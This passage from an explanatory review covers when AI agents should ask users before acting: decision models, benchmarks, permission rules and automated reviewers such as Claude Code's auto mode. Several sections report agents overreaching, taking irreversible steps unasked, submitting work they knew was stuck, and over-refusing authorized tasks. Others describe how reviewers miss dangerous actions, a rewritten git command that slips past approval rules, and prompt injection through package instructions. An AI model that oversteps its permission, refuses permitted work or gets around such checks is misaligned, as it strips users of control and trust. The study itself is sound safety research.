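An agent that skips a question to save the user some time risks taking an action the user would have refused. Researchers have calculated when a question is worth asking, both for single actions and for tasks with many steps. Today's agents mostly rely on trained judgment instead, and several 2026 benchmarks measure how good that judgment is.

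### A threshold for acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email on a user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Let B be what the user gains if the program performs a wanted action instead of doing nothing, and L what the user loses if it performs an unwanted one. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, acting brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × L. The program should act when the gain is larger:

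p × B > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (L + B)

Suppose moving the nine o'clock call saves the user 5 minutes if they want it moved, but leads to 100 minutes of apologies and rearranging if they don't. The threshold is 100 / 105, so the inbox assistant should move the call only if it is at least 95% sure the user wants it moved.

The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window does more harm then. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help.

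Horvitz then adds the option of asking. If a question takes time c and the user always answers correctly, asking beats doing nothing when p × B is greater than c, and beats acting when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. If the question takes a quarter of a minute, the assistant should leave the call alone when p is below 5%, move it without asking when p is above 99.75%, and ask in between. Asking is the best choice over nearly the whole range because the question is quick and the answer is reliable. If the question took more than about 4.8 minutes, asking would never be the best choice.

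When LookOut couldn't identify a date in a message, it showed the user the most relevant week and left the rest to them. Horvitz recommends doing less when uncertain, because a small correct step saves the user from undoing a large mistake. The assistant could similarly draft an invitation for a new time and leave it unsent.

### When the user may miss the error

The thresholds of 5% and 99.75% depend on the user answering correctly. Let d be the chance that a user who sees a prompt rejects an unwanted action, and assume for now that users never reject wanted ones. Acting without asking then costs (1 − p) × L on average. Asking costs c, plus (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L for the unwanted actions that the user approves anyway. Asking is better when:

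c < (1 − p) × d × L

The table shows the right-hand side, the average time a prompt saves, for an action that the user is 98% likely to want. The example is illustrative, but Anthropic's testers did have refusal rates of 13.6% overall and 5% late in a session.

| Chance that the user rejects an unwanted action | Minutes saved if an error costs 100 minutes | Minutes saved if an error costs 2 minutes |
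|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| 13.6% | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.002 |

If a prompt takes 0.25 minutes and an error wastes 100 minutes, the prompt is clearly worth showing to a fully attentive user. At 13.6% attention, it saves barely more time than it takes, and at 5% it takes more time than it saves. If attention falls during a session, the same question about the same action can be worth asking at the start but not at the end.

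When an error wastes only 2 minutes, even a user who catches every error saves less than three seconds per prompt. If one click restores an archived newsletter, the assistant should archive it without asking and let the user correct the occasional mistake.

The rule still overstates the value of prompts, because users sometimes reject actions they want, and they see far more wanted actions than unwanted ones. If they refused 1% of wanted actions and lost 5 minutes each time, each prompt would add 0.05 minutes of lost time on average, enough to make it lose more time than it saves at 13.6%.

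A prompt can also make the user less attentive to later ones. The testers' refusal rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts, or roughly 0.24 points per prompt. If the prompts caused all of that fall, which is uncertain, and 50 similar ones were still to come, one extra prompt would add 50 × 0.0024 × 2 = 0.24 minutes lost to missed errors, nearly doubling the total time lost to that prompt.

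Passing the test doesn't make an action safe to propose, because the test only compares asking with acting. Suppose an error loses the user 1,000 minutes, and the user catches 13.6% of errors when prompted. A prompt then saves 2.7 minutes per action on average, well over the time it takes. But the errors that the user approves still lose an average of 17 minutes per proposed action, while the wanted actions gain only 4.9. The assistant should therefore leave that action to the user. For the most harmful actions, a block is better than a prompt that people rarely read closely.

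### Where to put checks in a long task

Horvitz's threshold applies to one action at a time. In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so the value of a check also depends on how much work the user would have to redo. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model this problem in *When Should Users Check?*. Unlike confirmation prompts, their checks have the user inspect work the agent has already done.

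In a first observational study, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, including travel booking, image editing and a cooking game. They usually followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. Then they corrected the first wrong step and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

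The model finds the schedule of checks that minimises the expected time for this cycle. Let V(i) be the shortest expected time to finish once the user knows that every step up to step i is right. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is:

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(steps i + 1 to j are all right) × V(j) + Σ P(first error is at step m) × [diagnose(i + 1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

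The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. If all the steps are right, the user continues from j. If the first error is at m, T(i, j) includes the diagnosis, the correction and the repeated work, and the user continues from the last good step, m − 1. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks.

Since the user always checks the finished task, the calculation can start at the end and work backwards. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose probabilities of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. They assume that confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and they leave out correction time because the user has to correct each error no matter when they find it.

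If only step 5 remains, the user confirms it (1 unit). With a probability of 0.15 it is wrong, and the user inspects it, waits for the agent to redo it and is back where they started. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85 = 1.53. With steps 4 and 5 remaining, checking after each takes 3.06 units and checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so the user should wait. Working back to the start gives these results:

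| Last step known to be right | Best next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

A run without errors therefore has two checks, after steps 2 and 5. Checking every step would take 8.96 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.68. The early check is worthwhile because steps 1 and 2 are both correct only 49% of the time, whereas the last three steps are all correct 65% of the time. This schedule matches the one from Zhou and colleagues if their "starting at state 1" means before step 1 has run.

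Forty-eight people tested the approach by supervising simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and the cooking game. Each participant did every task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

Intermediate checks saved more time the earlier the agent went wrong. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because all of the paired trials contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have none, and an extra check in those runs would only add time.

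Participants also never tried a simpler schedule, such as a check every four steps. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best policy that placed checks at random. But every step in a simulated task had the same chance of success, so there was little to gain from choosing where to place the checks. Placement should matter more when some steps are much less reliable than others, as in the five-step example.

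The right number of checks falls quickly as agents improve. Under the model, the best policy for a 16-step image-editing task is to check almost every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only the finished result if each step succeeds 99% of the time.

### What the time model leaves out

The model requires results to be clearly right or wrong, and users to be able to tell which. But in Zhou and colleagues' own observations, people missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants. Two of these were hotel bookings, where the agent might have chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and nobody could say for certain that this was wrong. In the model, a user who misses an error then treats every earlier step as correct, and later looks for the problem in the wrong place.

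The other large assumption is that the agent can redo any step, so an error found afterwards loses the user only time. This is reasonable for image editing. But if the inbox assistant moves the wrong call, the colleague will have read the notice before a check two steps later. Such a step needs a check before it runs, even if the agent almost always gets it right. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions and counting money and risk as well as time, but they didn't test either.

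Their model also assumes that the user is free to answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study one person who supervises several agents, each missing a fact it needs. An agent can ask the person, search existing records for the answer, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. This model applies separate penalties for notifying the person, for the person's answering and for each period of delay.

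Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask the user. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the answer is in the user's mail, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The chance of success is 40% on the first search, 33% on the second and 25% on the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

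An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it continues. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The best question for the person to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so no rule that scores each agent separately is always best. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The policy must be given the chance that each search will succeed, and it assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

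### Agents that ask too little

All of these models need probabilities as inputs. LookOut estimated one probability for one kind of action, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. An agent that can take almost any action has to judge whether to ask in situations where nobody has measured the probabilities.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice that they lack a fact. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a database question might ask for "quick pit stops" without specifying how quick. Most gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but that person answered only those about the gaps.

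The benchmark scores both how many gaps the agent asks about (recall) and how many of its questions concern a real gap (precision). It combines them in a harmonic mean called Ask-F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. These are the results for the database tasks, where an agent solved a task if any of three attempts succeeded:

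| Model | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of one class of failures it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

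The drop is so steep partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and required an agent to resolve every gap to pass. The results show that agents often guess when they should ask, but not how often ordinary tasks contain such gaps. The researchers also trained a smaller model, rewarding it for each relevant question and penalising it for irrelevant or repeated ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

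*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%.

Some agents recognised the problem only after an irreversible step. For example, an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook on the next departure might cancel, find no suitable seat and only then tell the user, who now has no flight. An agent can avoid many such failures by looking up everything it needs before it changes anything.

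### Agents that ask too much

In other benchmarks, models err the other way and hold back too often. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 descriptions of an agent about to act at work, with the relevant evidence, and had them decide whether to proceed or hold. Asking the user counted as holding. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held.

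Many of the wrongly held actions resembled a famous scandal but came with evidence that resolved the risk. For example, all 30 combinations held a credit-limit increase even though its fairness checks were complete and signed. The benchmark's owner decided the correct answers, so they are open to dispute. When they were replaced with the majority view of three other raters, wrongly held actions rose to 41.1% and wrongly allowed ones fell to 0.36%, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the owner's labels.

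Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, found excessive caution in agents using simulated tools. They wrote several versions of each task, including one that looked risky but was authorized and one that looked routine but involved a forbidden action. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorized tasks. Kimi K3 blocked just as many forbidden actions and completed 58.7% of the authorized tasks, so GPT-5.5's extra caution didn't make it any safer in this test. Some of the incomplete tasks were ordinary failures, but for 16 of the 17 systems, the most common way to fail a matched pair was to fail only the authorized task.

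These results can be consistent with the finding that models ask too little, because the benchmarks test different problems. The forbidden actions in AgentBoundary are disguised harmful requests, and models are good at recognising harm. They also react to outward signs of harm even when the user has authorised the work. A missing fact in an ordinary database task has no such sign. An inbox assistant with these habits might hesitate over a permitted deletion, but guess which of two colleagues called Anna the user meant.

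### Judging an action and taking it

A model may also ask less often when it does a task than when it judges a description of the same task. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and code. For each proposed action, ten models chose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students supplied the reference answers. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have intervened, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted.

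In 48 of the scenarios, the models then had to carry out the task with tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the tool version didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and an agent that asked less may have chosen a safer action. Still, a model's answers about what it would do are poor evidence of how often it will check with the user.

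The scenarios also came in pairs that differed in one feature. When judging, every model became much less willing to act if the user hadn't requested the action, such as when they had asked only for a review of calendar conflicts. Most also held back more when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is worrying for an assistant that sends messages and moves meetings. However, each feature appeared in only three families of scenarios.

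How an agent words its question affects what it can do with the answer. Pochampally answered agents' mid-task questions with a plain "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents went ahead after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after a third of questions about timing. If an agent asks "Shall I move the call, and when would suit you?", a plain yes leaves the time open and the agent has to ask again. It can avoid the second exchange by proposing a time, as in "Shall I move the call to Thursday at ten?", which the user can settle in one word.

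Three of the models also received written rules that determined when to act and when to ask. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all their errors were unnecessary questions. These models could apply a clear rule but had trouble inferring one from a vague request. If a user writes "ask me before you move any meeting with other people in it", the agent doesn't have to judge when to ask about moving a meeting.

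## Standing rules and automated review: deciding without asking each time

With a standing rule, a user decides in advance whether an agent may take a whole class of actions, must ask first or must never take them. An example is "ask me before you move any meeting with other people in it". Products also reduce prompts by using an automated reviewer, a second model that checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. Users set rules before seeing the specific actions they will cover, while the reviewer checks each specific action without information about how the user would have answered.

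### From a user's words to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They compared how users specify a rule, how the software derives an internal policy from it, and how it enforces that policy. For example, a rule might forbid an inbox assistant from emailing anyone outside the user's company.

| Stage | Some of the options | In the inbox example |
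|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Fixed choices, structured rules, plain language | The user types a sentence |
| Deriving | Exact copy, fixed translation, translation or prediction by a model | A model turns the sentence into a condition on the recipient's address |
| Enforcing | Ordinary code, a question to the user, a model's judgment | Code compares each address with the company's domain |

A rule can go wrong at any stage. Code that checks addresses gives the same result every time, but if the model translated the rule into code that checks only the "To" field, the assistant can still copy in an outsider.

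Twelve of the 21 systems try to spare users from writing detailed rules, eleven base their rules on formal methods, and twelve enforce their rules without letting a model decide. None does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested were better at letting users change their minds, but they tended either to ask about nearly everything or to leave the decision to a model that users could barely see or control. Even with "Needs approval" selected in its chat app, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the log marked the request as needing no approval. Users could turn off this hidden review only by giving up the tool. Codex had an explicit setting for automated review that was off by default, but the setting applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT needed permission to reach a Gmail mailbox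 through its own connection, but its agent mode opened the same mailbox through its remote browser without permission.

Models seldom break a clear rule they have been given. In a separate test by Pochampally, models from five families acted without asking in only 2 of the 600 cases where a standing policy required approval. Working out which actions a rule covers is harder. Ting Yan studied this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by building software that sits between an agent and its tools. A model reads each tool's name and description and labels the tool's consequences, such as spending or deleting, so that one rule can cover tools from many companies.

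Yan tested the model on 100 tools that hadn't been used to refine the instructions. Its labels included the main action chosen by human annotators for 90% of the tools, and matched their full set of labels for 69%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions to 7%. Yan concludes that the software isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

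### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines rules with review. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through these steps, with some exceptions for especially sensitive files and deletions:

1. If the action matches one of the user's allow, ask or deny rules, the rule settles it.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead.
3. Most other actions, including most shell commands and network requests, go to the reviewer.
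4. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule it broke, and can look for another way.

The review requests that Claude Code itself sends contain the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because a prompt injection would arrive in them. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overreach. When it removed the user's messages along with the other two, the reviewer blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

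Under this design, if the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

The reviewer's written instructions sort actions into tiers, which Anthropic lets users and administrators edit. These are some of the defaults:

| Treatment | Example | Can the user's request clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never approved | Sending private code or passwords to an outside service | No, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally |
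| Blocked | Mass deletion in cloud storage, or a "force push", which overwrites the shared history of a project | Yes, if the message specifically describes the action |
| Allowed | Installing packages the project already lists, or deleting jobs the agent started in the same session | No clearance needed |

A request must be specific to count as clear. "Clean up the repo" does not authorize a force push, and neither does "you can force-push" unless the user names the branch. Approval normally covers one action, so the next force push needs new approval.

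A user can also tighten the limits by writing "don't push", which the reviewer treats as a reason to block. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for each decision, so the limit is lost if the harness condenses the history and drops that message. Summer Yue's instruction may have been lost in the same way. A deny rule in the settings file still applies after the history is condensed.

Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command. Narrow rules, such as one for a project's tests, stay in force, and the commands they allow skip the reviewer. If the agent runs one of these commands with an argument the user didn't foresee, nothing checks it. Users can send every shell command to the reviewer instead, but then they wait for more checks.

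Rules that require approval have a similar gap because they match the text of a command. A rule for commands that begin with `git push` triggers an approval prompt even in auto mode, but it misses the same operation written as `git -C folder push`.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. These thresholds catch an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, or a reviewer that is too strict. They don't help when the reviewer wrongly allows an action, because no block occurs.

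### Review in Codex and Kiro

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate Codex agent can approve actions outside the sandbox in the user's place. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have prompted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

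Trębacz and colleagues give a reason for separating the two roles. Training has optimized the working agent to finish the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The Codex reviewer takes into account a user's explicit approval of a denied action, but according to OpenAI's documentation, it can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

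Kiro's reviewer can also pass an action to the user when it is unsure. Giri and Raina report that during one week of internal use, rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled about 30%. The reviewer sent about 2% of the actions it handled to the user and blocked under 1%. The user therefore got roughly six questions from the reviewer for every 1,000 actions, plus any from their own "ask" rules.

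### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Auto mode's reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of overreach, the second pass raised the share of cases missed from 6.6% to 17%.

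In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. A person who presses "Allow" on a familiar-looking prompt makes much the same mistake.

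Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

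These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode led to more harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%), so auto mode would have the lower percentage but slightly more harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode. Users also chose their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. The comparison understates auto mode's benefit if they used it for larger and riskier jobs, and overstates the benefit if they kept manual approval for their most dangerous systems.

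Anthropic also hired outside companies to attack auto mode. Some of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks got past the reviewer, though fewer did after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against current Claude models in auto mode. Hardly any succeeded with auto mode off either, so most of that resistance came from the models.

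### What the reviewer can't know

Outside researchers found far more mistakes when users left their limits unstated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The agent also tries to delete another person's files, and the reviewer approves. The three products' reviewers approved 54% to 93% of such out-of-scope actions.

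The researchers then added one sentence to each request with the missing limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files in a particular project. They sent the same recorded actions through review again, with and without that sentence:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, without limits | Out-of-scope actions approved, with limits | Permitted actions blocked, without limits | Permitted actions blocked, with limits |
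|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The benchmark's answer key contained limits that the reviewers never received, which partly explains the high error rates. But people also leave limits out of real requests. A user may know which files belong to a colleague, and no reviewer can work that out from the request. This is the best argument for asking the user, though asking works only if the prompt shows whose files they are.

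Stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. But when the request included the limits, the agents proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 complete reruns. A sentence about scope takes a few seconds to write and improves both the agent's work and the review of it, so it is hard to treat rules and automated review as competing alternatives.

A reviewer may also be unable to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell what it will remove. In one project it removes only the build files, while in another it removes the source code and its history.

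Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot before running each command in a sandbox. A reviewer then reads a short report of what the command changed, what secrets it read and what it tried to send. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot. On tasks where an ordinary-looking tool hid the damage, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper also blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. The comparison included Anthropic's auto mode but used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

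Caper works because the sandbox has no network access and every effect stays inside it. An inbox assistant can't try out an email this way, because restoring a snapshot can't undo a message that a colleague has already received.

### One simulated day under three designs

Yan tested how people without a software background use these controls. On 4 and 5 August 2026, Yan recruited US residents online, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and kept 113 participants after applying preset exclusion criteria. Each supervised a scripted assistant through the same day of 18 actions, covering an inbox, a trip to the airport and the evening's remaining tasks. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride, and the other seven were overreach.

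Participants used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval (34 people), they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review (44 people), a model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- With their own rules (35 people), they first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

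| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Most required actions went ahead under every design. After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

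The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants, who approved 133 (two thirds). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

| Overreach action | Approved, per-action approval | Approved, automated review | Approved when an "ask" rule produced a prompt |
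|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

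People with "ask" rules approved each of these actions more often than the other groups did. The last column leaves out those who chose "never", who may well have been the strictest, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, about 60% of the overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps choosing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't record their reasons.

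Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among the people recruited before then, the gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

"Ask" was a sensible choice given how broad the categories were. Before the simulated day, participants answered two questions in each category, such as whether the assistant could pay a small necessary fee and whether it could buy an optional extra. People whose two answers differed usually chose "ask" for that category. The day's tasks never required reading private information, so "never" would have blocked both overreach actions in that category without hindering any task. However, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" there, and they had no way to know in advance what the tasks would require.

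Yan suggests that an interface should show people which actions an "ask" rule will send to them for approval, and should propose narrower rules based on their decisions. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow all messages to that colleague and still be prompted about messages to strangers. Yan didn't test either idea.

Automated review performed better in this experiment than the 53.9% suggests. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, and the rest of the failure occurred because people approved them. A reviewer that blocked everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

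The experiment also counts an action as overreach even if the participant was happy to approve it. Nearly everybody allowed the call to the airport, and some people do want travel insurance. If someone approves an action with full attention, they have authorized it, even if their original request didn't cover it. But some of these approvals don't seem to reflect settled wishes. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led the assistant to request approval for an overreach action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and the participant approved it in 24 of them.

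### Why people did better than Anthropic's testers

People who answered every prompt in Yan's experiment refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the required ones. By comparison, Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

Session length explains only a little. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes and saw at most 18 prompts, and Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated. But even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17%.

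The wording probably mattered more. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved, and kept the tool's technical name behind an icon. Anyone can see that "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" isn't part of booking a ride, but even a programmer can miss what a shell command does.

The actions also differed in kind. Participants could spot overreach just by comparing the action with the task, but testers had to understand what a command would do to recognise it as dangerous. Overreach was also common in Yan's day, at seven of 18 actions, so people had reason to stay alert after the first one, whereas Anthropic planted only one dangerous command in each session.

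Yan's participants also knew what to look for. The instructions told them that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were in a study about coding. The questions before the task described several of the later overreach actions, including buying a pass and reading private messages, as things the user hadn't asked for. This preparation may have helped as much as the plain wording did. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to show the same actions to similar people without the preparation, as commands for some and as plain sentences for others.

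Until somebody runs that experiment, we can't use either figure to predict how well a person at home will supervise an inbox assistant. The plain wording should help that person, but nobody will have warned them about the lounge pass that morning.

### Objections to automated review

The programmer Simon Willison responded to Anthropic's figures on his blog on 8 August 2026. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that a reviewer that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. He worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage, and calls for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on it. He describes one attack in which a package's instructions present malicious software as a normal step before running tests, and he isn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against it.

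How much the 11% matters depends on how often an agent tries something dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, six attempts would have a 50% chance of at least one success, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. For most users, though, such attempts are rare. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven actions in 10,000. If those denials were all correct and the reviewer catches about 90% of dangerous actions, as it did in Trębacz and colleagues' synthetic tests of overreach, then slightly fewer than one dangerous action gets through for every 10,000 actions. This is a rough estimate, and somebody who runs agents all day could reach 10,000 actions within weeks.

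Anthropic replies that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who manually approve every action with care. The evidence supports both claims. Most people don't review prompts carefully, so most would be safer with the automated reviewer. Someone who reads every prompt and knows who owns which files has good reason to stay in Manual mode.

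Automated review can also be opaque. Michael and Roesner object to review that users can't see or switch off, as in Claude's chat app. The coding products are more open. Claude Code can print the reviewer's full rules and lists recent denials so that the user can retry them, and OpenAI has published its default policy. But a list of denials leaves out the actions the reviewer allowed, which users would also need to see to find its mistakes.

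Published rules don't make the verdicts predictable either. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it wrongly approved 13, then 10, then 16. In *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed one change to a scheduled payment and denied two others that differed only in the amount. Those verdicts may have been right, since a wrong amount is a good reason to deny a payment, but a user can't tell in advance which changes the reviewer will allow.

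A user who needs the assistant never to delete mail shouldn't depend on an automated reviewer whose verdict can change from one run to the next. Trębacz and colleagues say they don't expect reviewers of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. People are inconsistent too, and written rules have gaps, as the `git push` example shows. Willison looks for ways to run agents without access to the data and tools that could do harm. For an inbox assistant, that could mean a mail connection with no permission to delete.

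## Reversibility: what can be undone, by whom and for how long

The reversibility of an action is the degree to which somebody can undo its effects. It depends on four questions:

- Can anyone restore the earlier state?
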